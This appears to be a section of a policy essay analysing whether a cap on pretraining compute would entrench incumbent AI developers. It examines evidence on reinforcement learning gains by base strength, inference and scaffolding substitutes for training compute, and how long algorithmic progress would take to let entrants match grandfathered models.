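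### What fine-tuning on examples adds

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model solutions it would never have found by itself, which RL on its own cannot do. The result depends heavily on the quality and variety of the examples. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on maths problems. With one worked solution per problem, fine-tuning did worse than RL on the first attempt. With about 23 solutions per problem, it beat RL when the model had 8 or 32 attempts. As they point out, that many good solutions usually have to come from paid experts or a frontier model, and incumbents own the frontier models.

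In the same study, fine-tuning on maths lowered the average score on six tests of other subjects by 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL left those scores almost unchanged. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged the Gemma model more broadly than it did the Qwen model, probably because the training examples were generated by a larger Qwen model. A company can tolerate these losses if it keeps the original weights and trains a separate copy for each field, but that produces several specialist models without improving the general one.

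### Does the same RL budget yield more on a stronger base?

In Cursor's experiment, the better-pretrained copies of a small model performed better after identical RL, but that alone doesn't show that they gained more from it. On the S-curve, a stronger base could have a higher ceiling, a faster climb or both, and these would affect the incumbent's lead differently.

Suppose the incumbent's base model scores 30% on a test and the entrant's scores 20%. RL would eventually add 40 points to the incumbent's score, half of them after one unit of compute (with B = 1). The middle column below assumes that the entrant's model would also gain 40 points but would need four times as much compute to get halfway. The last column assumes that it would get halfway with the same compute as the incumbent's but would gain only 30 points in total.

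| RL compute used by each company | Incumbent's lead if the entrant climbs more slowly | Incumbent's lead if the entrant gains less in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 1 | 22 | 15 |
| 4 | 22 | 18 |
| 16 | 16 | 19 |
| 100 | 11 | 20 |

The incumbent's lead more than doubles and then shrinks back if the entrant is only slower, but it grows and stays large if the entrant has less to gain. In practice, the lead in the first case might last longer than the table suggests, because companies keep adding new kinds of problems to their RL. Each new kind starts a new curve, so an incumbent that improves faster could always be ahead on the newest problems.

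The best evidence that stronger base models improve faster with RL comes from the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, who pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights and tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Models with lower prediction error after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL, and this relationship became almost perfect at the largest RL budgets (a rank correlation with an absolute value of 0.99).

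They also found that, over the range they studied, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly fixed number of points to a model's score. Models that had seen more tokens in pretraining tended to gain more points per tenfold increase (a correlation of 0.84). If an incumbent's model gained 8 points per tenfold increase and an entrant's gained 6, the incumbent's lead would grow by 4 points over a hundredfold increase. The team found the same pattern in a one-billion-weight language model that they pretrained mainly on mathematical text, saving 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

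The experiments used small models and mostly one board game, and the pattern broke down on easy puzzles, where the stronger models already scored close to the maximum. Most of the runs were also too short to reveal a ceiling. Only the 20-million-weight model gave enough data to estimate one, and its better-pretrained versions had higher ceilings. When Shen and colleagues used their formula to find the best split of a fixed budget between pretraining and RL, RL's share rose with the budget, but only from about 20% to 28%, which left most of the budget for pretraining. A company that could add only RL would move further from the best split as it added more.

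Tan and colleagues compared much larger models, though without controlling how they were pretrained. They gave Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights the same RL training and found that larger ones learned more from the same compute. This advantage leveled off above about 32 billion weights, and with a small compute budget the 32-billion-weight model beat the largest because it could train for more steps. Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights followed a similar curve. The largest Llama reached about 50% on the final test, against 59% for a Qwen model of nearly the same size, so the number of weights is a poor guide to the strength of a base model.

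Tan and colleagues measure learning by the proportion by which extra compute reduces the error rate, so a model that "learned more" may have gained fewer percentage points. Suppose a strong model gets 40% of problems wrong and a weak one 60%. Ten times the compute cuts the strong model's errors by a fifth, to 32%, and the weak model's by 15%, to 51%. The strong model has learned more by this measure, but it has gained 8 points and the weak one 9, so its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 19. Which measure matters depends on the use, and the ratio of error rates probably matters more for a long task in which any mistake ruins the result.

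Khatri and colleagues ran their RL method on an 8-billion-weight model and on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model. Scout had a far higher performance ceiling, and it overtook the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. But Scout probably started higher too, so we can't infer from its higher ceiling how much of the difference RL added.

Patel and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that a weak base model lowers the best performance later training can reach. In their mathematical model, pretraining decides which features of the data the later stages can use. If pretraining missed something relevant, no amount of RL can recover it. The remaining error falls with the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so four times the data halves it. This assumes that post-training never changes those features, but RL on a real model adjusts all the weights and may repair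 some of the gaps.

The strongest evidence against a growing lead is from Bansal and colleagues. They pretrained one model with a billion weights and another with 4 billion on the same 50 billion tokens, then ran RL on maths problems until the models stopped improving, so the final scores were close to each model's ceiling. The larger model was better both before and after RL, but its lead did not grow.

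They then pretrained the smaller model on an extra 10 billion tokens, mostly maths and reasoning text, and RL improved it substantially more than it had improved either of the other models. The extra text raised the pretraining compute by only 20%, while the larger model had needed four times as much. The chess results are similar, since the speed of learning depended more on the number of tokens than on the number of weights.

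I don't think these studies settle the matter for the largest models. Shen and colleagues note that varying both stages at that scale would be prohibitively expensive, and a comparison between 1 and 4 billion weights may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger. The clearest evidence for a widening gap would come from RL runs that used the same method and continued until they levelled off, if bases with more pretraining compute gained more points on tasks where no model scored close to the maximum.

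If the small-scale results carry over to larger models, entrants have a way to compete that the simple argument for incumbent advantage leaves out. A pretraining cap limits an entrant's compute but not its choice of text, so the entrant could train a base model specifically to respond well to later RL. Incumbents trained their base models before the cap and may have chosen the data with other aims. To match the entrant in this respect, an incumbent would need to continue pretraining its old model on better text, if the regulator allowed that.

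## How much do longer thinking, tools and scaffolding add without more training?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but a company can also get better results without changing them, by letting the model reason for longer, choosing among many attempts, or building better software around it. A cap on pretraining compute alone would not restrict any of these methods. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds governments have adopted so far do not cover inference either.

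On many tasks, longer thinking, tools and scaffolding can make up for about a tenfold difference in training compute. Anyone who can rent a model can use most of these methods, so an incumbent can't easily keep the gains to itself. But incumbents can use them too, and the methods usually help stronger base models more on hard problems.

### Three ways to use the same weights

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls longer reasoning sequential inference scaling. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each new token can draw on everything it has already written. The model can split a problem into parts and go back to correct mistakes. Current models do this well largely because of RL training.

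In parallel inference scaling, a model answers the same question many times without seeing its earlier answers. A program that tests each answer, a second model that rates them, or a simple vote can then pick one.

Scaffolding gives a model things it lacks, such as tools or a record of its earlier work. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that could use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer needed fine-tuning to use its tools, which took roughly 0.1% of its original training compute.

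### Many attempts and the need for a checker

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. Suppose a weak model succeeds 2% of the time and a strong one 20%:

| Attempts by each model | Weak model (p = 0.02) | Strong model (p = 0.2) | Strong model's lead |
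|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| 10 | 18% | 89% | 71 points |
| 100 | 87% | nearly 100% | 13 points |
| 300 | 99.8% | nearly 100% | almost none |

When both models make the same number of attempts, the strong model's lead first grows and then disappears as that number rises. The weak model can match the strong one at any number of attempts by making about 11 times as many. So if a right answer is easy to recognise, an entrant can make up for a large difference in single-attempt skill by making more attempts.

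Usually nobody can recognise the right answer so reliably. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. The weak model produces so many wrong answers that only about 29% of its accepted answers are right, compared with 83% for the strong model. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise either figure, because the system stops at the first accepted answer.

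Voting can be even worse for the weak model. If it gives the right answer 2% of the time and one specific wrong answer 10% of the time, a vote over many attempts will pick the wrong one. Voting may help the strong model if it gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. If a model scores 20% because it always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. Scores on real tests therefore tend to improve more slowly than the formula predicts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports results for OpenAI's o3 on 400 public puzzles from an early version of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests. The model scored 82.8% with 6 samples per puzzle and 91.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times the compute.

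### How much training compute can inference replace?

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far training and inference compute can substitute for each other. For most language tasks, they expected that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer.

Their analysis of AlphaCode, a program-writing system, shows that extra inference can replace more training when the system can check its answers. When it could test every program it wrote, they estimated that a millionfold increase in inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. They have low confidence in that estimate, which extrapolates well beyond the data. When it could submit only ten programs per problem, however many it wrote, extra inference could replace at most a tenfold increase in training, which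 took about 28 times the inference. On an easier maths test, generating more samples stopped helping after a certain point, even with unlimited checking.

Davidson and colleagues measured a wider set of techniques by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model that took C FLOP to train performs as well with a technique as an unaided model that took C′ FLOP, then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Most of the techniques studied improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times would, and many as much as increasing it more than 20 times. These estimates come from other researchers' published results, are often lower bounds, and each apply to particular tests. A calculator may improve arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would without improving translation at all, whereas more pretraining helps with both.

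These estimates predate the reasoning models that companies began releasing in late 2024. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) analyses public test results for more recent models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one group of models needed about 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The essay gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

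| Technique or test | Training compute it replaces | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (Davidson and colleagues) | over 9 times | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 maths answers with a second model (Davidson and colleagues) | over 26 times | 200 times |
| A coding agent called LATS (Davidson and colleagues) | over 10 times | about 80 times |
| Many programs, ten submissions (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 10 times | about 28 times |
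| Many programs, unlimited tests (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| GPQA Diamond at 70% (Ruiloba Portilla) | 10 times | 14 to 25 times the tokens |

The last row probably overstates the extra compute, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller. If a developer splits a tenfold cut in training compute evenly between weights and data, the model has about a third as many weights and uses about a third as much compute per token. Fourteen times the tokens then takes four to five times the compute. The figure is also rough because the training compute of most closed models is an outside estimate.

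An incumbent has already paid for its pretraining, but an entrant that closed the gap with longer reasoning would have to keep paying four or five times as much for every answer of the same quality. A firm that solves a few valuable problems a day may be able to absorb that cost. It would be much harder to absorb in a mass-market chatbot, where the incumbent could offer equally good answers at a lower price.

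The trade is also useful only over a few orders of magnitude in practice, with diminishing returns beyond that, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores plateaued for models from every half-year, although newer models could generally use more tokens before reaching the plateau.

### Can a weaker base catch up?

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this question in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They sorted 500 competition maths problems into five levels of difficulty by how often a version of Google's PaLM 2 solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They then gave the model extra compute in two ways, either by having it revise its own answer repeatedly or by using a second model to score each step of its solutions and guide a search towards promising ones.

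Researchers compared a smaller model given extra thinking with a model about 14 times larger, keeping total compute equal. The smaller model often did better on easy and intermediate problems. On the hardest problems, extra thinking helped very little, and more pretraining was the better use of compute. The larger model also compared better when the developer expected to answer many questions, because the smaller model has to repeat its extra thinking for each one.

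More recent results look even better for small models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion weights beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 maths problems, after the researchers matched the search method to the model and the problem's difficulty. As in Snell's experiment, a second model judged the steps, so the result doesn't measure the small model's ability alone. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

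These comparisons are less encouraging for entrants than they seem. Snell and colleagues had the larger model answer each question once, without extra thinking. If a rival used 100 attempts, an incumbent could do the same.

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. An entrant could therefore match an incumbent's short-reasoning results by reasoning for longer, but it would fall behind again once the incumbent used the same budget. The data cover only single runs of each test, so they do not rule out catching up through repeated sampling with a good checker.

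OpenAI's two gpt-oss models give some evidence on whether the lead also widens. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher on every test in the analysis. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised its score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model benefited more on harder tests. This fits the table of attempts above, where the strong model's lead grows while both models still fail often and shrinks once the strong model has little left to gain. But the analysis estimates each model's rate of improvement on each test from only two points, low and high reasoning effort.

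Davidson and colleagues add that some techniques work only once a model is large enough, and that step-by-step reasoning typically helps bigger models more. An entrant with a much weaker base model might get nothing from a technique that an incumbent finds very useful.

Diminishing returns limit how far an incumbent can pull ahead through longer thinking, tools and scaffolding. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if inference compute can substitute for training compute at a fixed rate, exponential growth in inference must bring the same diminishing returns as exponential growth in training. A company with ten times the budget would keep an advantage, but each further tenfold increase would add less. The paper acknowledges that very large amounts of inference might have qualitatively different effects, in which case the conclusion would not hold.

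Entrants can also design a base model for this kind of use. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who knows how much inference it will use should choose a different model size and amount of data. An entrant under a pretraining compute cap could halve the number of weights and double the training text without using more FLOP. Each attempt would then take about half as much compute, so the entrant could run twice as many. Incumbents already make a similar choice to save on running costs, though, so this might not close much of the gap.

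### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

A recent test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the software around a model can affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on both the share of games completed and how many actions the model takes compared with human players.

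ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model with two harnesses on the same set of unpublished games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
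| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Changing the harness mattered more than changing the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize uses the two harnesses for different purposes. The Standard harness, which it uses to compare companies, gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier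 work remains available. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the cases it solved with both harnesses.

OpenAI had already tried these two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

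These jumps are poor evidence of how much an incumbent could still gain during a cap. OpenAI trains its models with both features and already uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The better harness mostly restored the conditions the model was trained under, so customers were already getting much of the benefit. The results do show that a benchmark score can badly understate a model's ability when the harness doesn't match the model's training.

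They also offer a rough test of whether scaffolding helps strong and weak models alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, uses scores from different harnesses. intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes a note from OpenAI's scorecard estimating that Sol would score around 30% with the better harness. If so, Astra's lead over Sol was about 55 points with the Standard harness and about 70 with the better one. The stronger model would have gained more, but OpenAI may also have trained Astra to use the better harness's features, so the difference can't be attributed to the base model alone.

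A result from outside the large AI companies suggests the opposite. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its open-source kit for building agents reached that score with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. The harness saved each game's history in a file and let the model search it and run its own programs. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. Opus 5 had been far behind Astra with the Standard harness, and better scaffolding apparently closed the gap.

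That comparison may be unreliable because the developers reported the score themselves and appear to have used the 25 public games, whereas the official score comes from unpublished ones. Both models also scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer show which was stronger.

### What owners can do that renters can't

Strands Agents neither owned nor trained Opus 5, and any developer who uses OpenAI's API can use its two memory settings. An entrant without a strong base model can therefore get much of the gain from scaffolding by renting an incumbent's model, as long as the incumbent is willing to sell access.

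How quickly scaffolding improves matters less for incumbents' lead if everyone can use the improvements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements such as scaffolding, prompting and synthetic data add about a threefold gain in efficiency each year. If incumbents published or sold these enhancements, those who rent their models would keep pace, but incumbents that kept them for internal use could extend their advantage even with the base model unchanged.

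Owners also run the model at cost, without the markup that renters pay, and this advantage grows as a product relies more on inference scaling. According to Willison, Astra costs API customers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A renter who samples 100 answers of 20,000 tokens each would therefore pay $100 for the output alone. If the owner's cost were a quarter of the price, it would save $75 on the same work, but only 75 cents on a single answer.

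A renter can't see all of the model's reasoning either. ARC Prize could pass Astra's reasoning from one request to the next but could not read it. A renter in the same position gets the higher score but has less information for working out why the model failed. It also can't pass the unfinished reasoning to a competitor's model.

The owner can also train a model for a particular scaffold, as OpenAI does. Cursor did this too, but could only do so because it had the weights of Kimi K2.5. A firm that rents a model through an API mostly has to fit its software to the model, and may have to redo that work when the owner releases a new version.

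Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects that rapid growth in the inference used to serve customers would make openly published weights somewhat less important. If each answer needs a lot of compute, an entrant could download a good base model for free and still be unable to afford to run it as intensively as an incumbent runs its own.

Model owners may gain most from the inference they use internally. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested that companies could run an expensive, more capable version of a model internally to speed up their own AI research. A company can also turn extra inference into a lasting improvement by training the model on its own best answers, then repeating the process with the improved model. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop are in place, partly because the cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests has fallen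 by a median factor of about 73 a year. However, public data don't show whether companies are running such a loop.

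## How long could entrants be kept from building an equal base model?

Whether a pretraining cap keeps entrants from building an equal base model depends first on how much compute the incumbents used for their existing models. If their strongest base model took no more than the cap allows, an entrant may lawfully train its equal from the day the cap takes effect, and lacks only money and know-how, as it does now. If that model took more than the cap allows, extra money stops helping, and the entrant has to wait until better methods can produce an equal model with the permitted compute.

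In the first case, catching up gets cheaper every year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year and that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Together these lower the cost of a given base model by a factor of about 3.9 a year. A model that costs $500 million to match today would cost about $130 million in a year and $33 million in two. If anything, the cap helps this entrant, because incumbents can no longer extend their lead by using more compute.

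### The wait when an incumbent is above the cap

For the second case, a short formula gives the length of the wait. Call the compute behind the grandfathered model C_old and the most that an entrant may use C_cap. Suppose that methods improve steadily, so that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor *g* each year. After T years, a developer needs only C_old ÷ g^T to match the old model. The wait ends when this equals the cap:

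C_old ÷ g^T = C_cap

T = ln(C_old ÷ C_cap) ÷ ln(g)

If an incumbent's model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^26, an entrant needs a fivefold gain in efficiency to match it. If efficiency triples each year (*g* = 3), the wait is ln(5)/ln(3) = 1.46 years, or about 18 months. The wait is 11 months at *g* = 6 and 7 months at *g* = 16.

The wait grows only with the logarithm of the compute gap. If the incumbent had used 25 times the permitted compute, the wait at *g* = 3 would double to 35 months.

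The wait begins when the incumbent trains its model, using the methods of that time. If the cap takes effect a year later, an entrant at *g* = 3 has only about six months left to wait. The wait could also be longer, because the formula assumes that the entrant knows everything the incumbent knew. If the entrant's methods are half as efficient as the incumbent's were, the effective gap is tenfold and the wait grows from 18 months to 25. After the wait, the entrant still has to train its model.

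### How fast does training efficiency improve?

Published estimates of *g* run from under 2 to 60. The lowest comes from a controlled experiment described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Two researchers took one published model design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different pairings of design and text. They then compared how much compute each pairing needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. Better text contributed a factor of 12 over the whole period, and better model designs a factor of 3.7. But the largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the cap in the example, and the researchers suspect that many gains appear only at larger scale.

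In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues also trained small models, but they extrapolated their results to the scale of 2023 and estimated about 2.1 times a year. Most other estimates come from comparing released models, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several of them. The best known, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is 3 times a year for pretraining, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 6 with its main method. A cruder method, which the paper describes as "quite unreliable", gives a median of 10, with individual cases from 2 to 400.

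The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at MIRI, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper fits a trend to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including gains from post-training. Ho's best guess for all training is a factor of 10 a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

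| Estimate | *g* | Wait to close a fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small controlled runs | 1.57 | 43 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | 26 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining | 3 | 18 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 11 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess for all training | 10 | 8 months |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 7 months |
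| MIRI, high end | 60 | 5 months |

Other sources are closer to the middle of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who guessed about 4 in 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates to get about 2.5, although his main input is for the compute needed to run models, which may fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train them.

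Much of the spread comes from sparse data. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed about equally well, though GPT-5 took roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, a fivefold gain in compute efficiency each month would be an absurd 5^12 a year, or 244 million times. More likely, OpenAI was already using compute more efficiently when Grok 4 came out. An entrant can quickly match a model that was trained inefficiently, so the wait also depends on whose model it is trying to match.

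The highest figures are a poor guide to base models because they include post-training. Better post-training doesn't help an entrant train an equal base, and the incumbent can apply it to its old base too. Central estimates for pretraining mostly lie between 2 and 6, which implies a wait of 11 to 28 months in the example.

Even those figures may overstate how quickly an entrant could catch up, because developers have been able to learn from stronger models that already existed. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. Counting only the student's compute makes this look like an enormous gain in efficiency. Under a cap, entrants could use distillation only to the extent that they could get a stronger model's outputs.

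### Would methods improve as fast under a cap?

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect slower progress once compute stops growing. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. At small scale, the innovations they tested or found in earlier studies accounted for less than a 100-fold improvement. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. When extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

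An entrant gains nothing on an incumbent from either change, because the incumbent's model already has both. The entrant needs progress relative to the incumbent's latest recipe, which can be far slower than progress relative to an old one. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the difference with a series of ever larger models that all share one modern design. Efficiency grows by 63% a year when the models are compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when they are compared with ordinary Transformers.

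The remaining innovations in their reconstruction together give a factor of only about 2.6. If developers took six years to find them, *g* was 1.17, and a fivefold gap would take ten years to close. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because the experiments leave out improvements in data, stop at methods known in 2023, and extrapolate from models with fewer than 30 million weights. Epoch AI points out that capabilities rose during a recent year when training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. An entrant can use better data without a larger training run, though the researchers behind the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text.

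A cap might also slow the discovery of new methods. Some innovations show their benefit only in large tests, so researchers without large runs could miss them. This matters less for entrants, because a company that may not train above 10^26 FLOP couldn't use a method that helps only above that level. Entrants could still test anything that works below the cap, if they can afford to.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would have been possible if each project had been limited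 to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight modern GPUs.

Those limits are far tighter than a cap on pretraining runs at 10^26 FLOP. Barnett found that, excluding innovations that need almost no compute, the compute used per innovation grows about 2.5 times a year and would reach a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028. An entrant could then run a hundred such projects with the compute of one permitted pretraining run. His figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests at larger scale, so each innovation actually takes more compute. Still, a cap at this level would probably slow methods research only a little.

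Secrecy could delay entrants further. The formula uses a single *g*, which assumes that every company learns of each improvement at once, and Barnett could study only methods that developers had published. Suppose an incumbent's private methods improve sixfold a year, while the public methods an entrant relies on improve threefold. After 11 months, the incumbent can train a new base model within the cap that equals its old one. By then, the entrant has narrowed the original fivefold gap to about 1.9. After that, the incumbent's best base model improves too, and the gap widens to fourfold by the end of the second year. The gap between base models can therefore grow during a cap if incumbents find better methods and keep them secret.

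AI systems that do research could make this more likely. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and says that AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's latest models. If that happens, the owners of the strongest models will probably benefit first. Tadepalli simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself with a fixed stock of chips. It did in 49% of his simulations, and in the rest it usually didn't because efficiency improved too slowly. He doesn't treat the 49% as a probability, and his model leaves out limits on training compute.

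### Microsoft's MAI-2 Base

Microsoft's MAI-2 Base shows how a developer can catch up when no cap is in force. By Microsoft's own account, the model came close to the base of GPT-5.6 Sol, with a score of 0.819. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 80 billion of them for each token, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September.

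Even if each chip averaged 10^15 operations a second, the run would have used only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On that rough estimate, the example's cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have stopped it.

Microsoft is not a typical entrant, though, because it is a shareholder in OpenAI and its main cloud partner, and holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Neither company has published how much of OpenAI's know-how went into MAI-2 Base. Microsoft AI (2026) says that it trained an earlier model, MAI-Thinking-1, from scratch without distilling other companies' models. This makes it more plausible that Microsoft also developed MAI-2 Base independently, but doesn't establish it. Microsoft also didn't reach the frontier, since OpenAI already had a model at about 0.76.

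Companies that train at about the same time can also differ widely in efficiency. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, Microsoft claims that its MAI-2 Base used pretraining compute 4 to 12 times as efficiently as the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If that is right, DeepSeek would need between 15 and 27 months of progress at *g* = 3 to match that efficiency, even without a cap.

Microsoft plans to license the weights to trusted partners, according to Exame. An entrant might therefore license a strong base model instead of training one. It might also start from openly released weights, as Cursor did.

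### Do diminishing returns make the gap unimportant?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that a lead in compute matters less and less as models grow. It uses a standard formula for how the average prediction error L falls with training compute C:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can remove the 1.7, and the remaining error shrinks slowly as compute grows. (These values come from different text and can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.76.) Using five times as much compute lowers the error by 0.064 at 10^23 FLOP, but by only 0.022 at 10^26. A grandfathered model trained with five times the capped compute would therefore start with a small lead in prediction, and better methods would keep reducing it.

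The paper considers a weaker developer whose budget stays fixed while the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Even so, the leader's advantage in prediction error peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. With an older estimate of how error falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years. A cap would stop the growth in the leader's pretraining compute, so the two developers should converge sooner.

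But a small difference in average error may matter a great deal. Under another formula in the paper, an ideal observer would need only about 120 tokens of text to tell with 95% confidence which of two models predicts better when their average errors differ by 0.022. The advantage also lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. The evidence from real models is mixed. On a knowledge test, the gap between the best model and the best low-priced model has narrowed markedly, but when the researchers compared models by size, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, since such models can learn skills that human text doesn't teach.

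Under a compute cap, base models seem likely to converge in prediction error, but it is much less certain that the products would become equally useful. Pachocki expects ever smaller reductions in error to bring larger jumps in ability, which is nearly the opposite of convergence in ability. The error of Microsoft's new base model is only 0.06 higher than that of the model that began OpenAI's run of mathematical results. thezvi accepts that the results arrived with that model but doubts that its lower error caused them, because everything else about the models was improving too.

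### When the limit is on prediction error

The formula for the wait doesn't apply to a limit on perplexity of the kind Pachocki proposes. Under such a limit, better methods would reduce the compute needed to train the permitted model but could not make it stronger. After 18 months at *g* = 3, an entrant could reach the limit with a fifth of the compute it once needed.

| | Incumbent's model within the limit | Incumbent's model past the limit |
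|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Entrants can match it at once, given money and know-how | Entrants must wait for better methods |
| Perplexity limit | Entrants can match it at once, using as much compute as they need | Entrants cannot match it until the limit moves |

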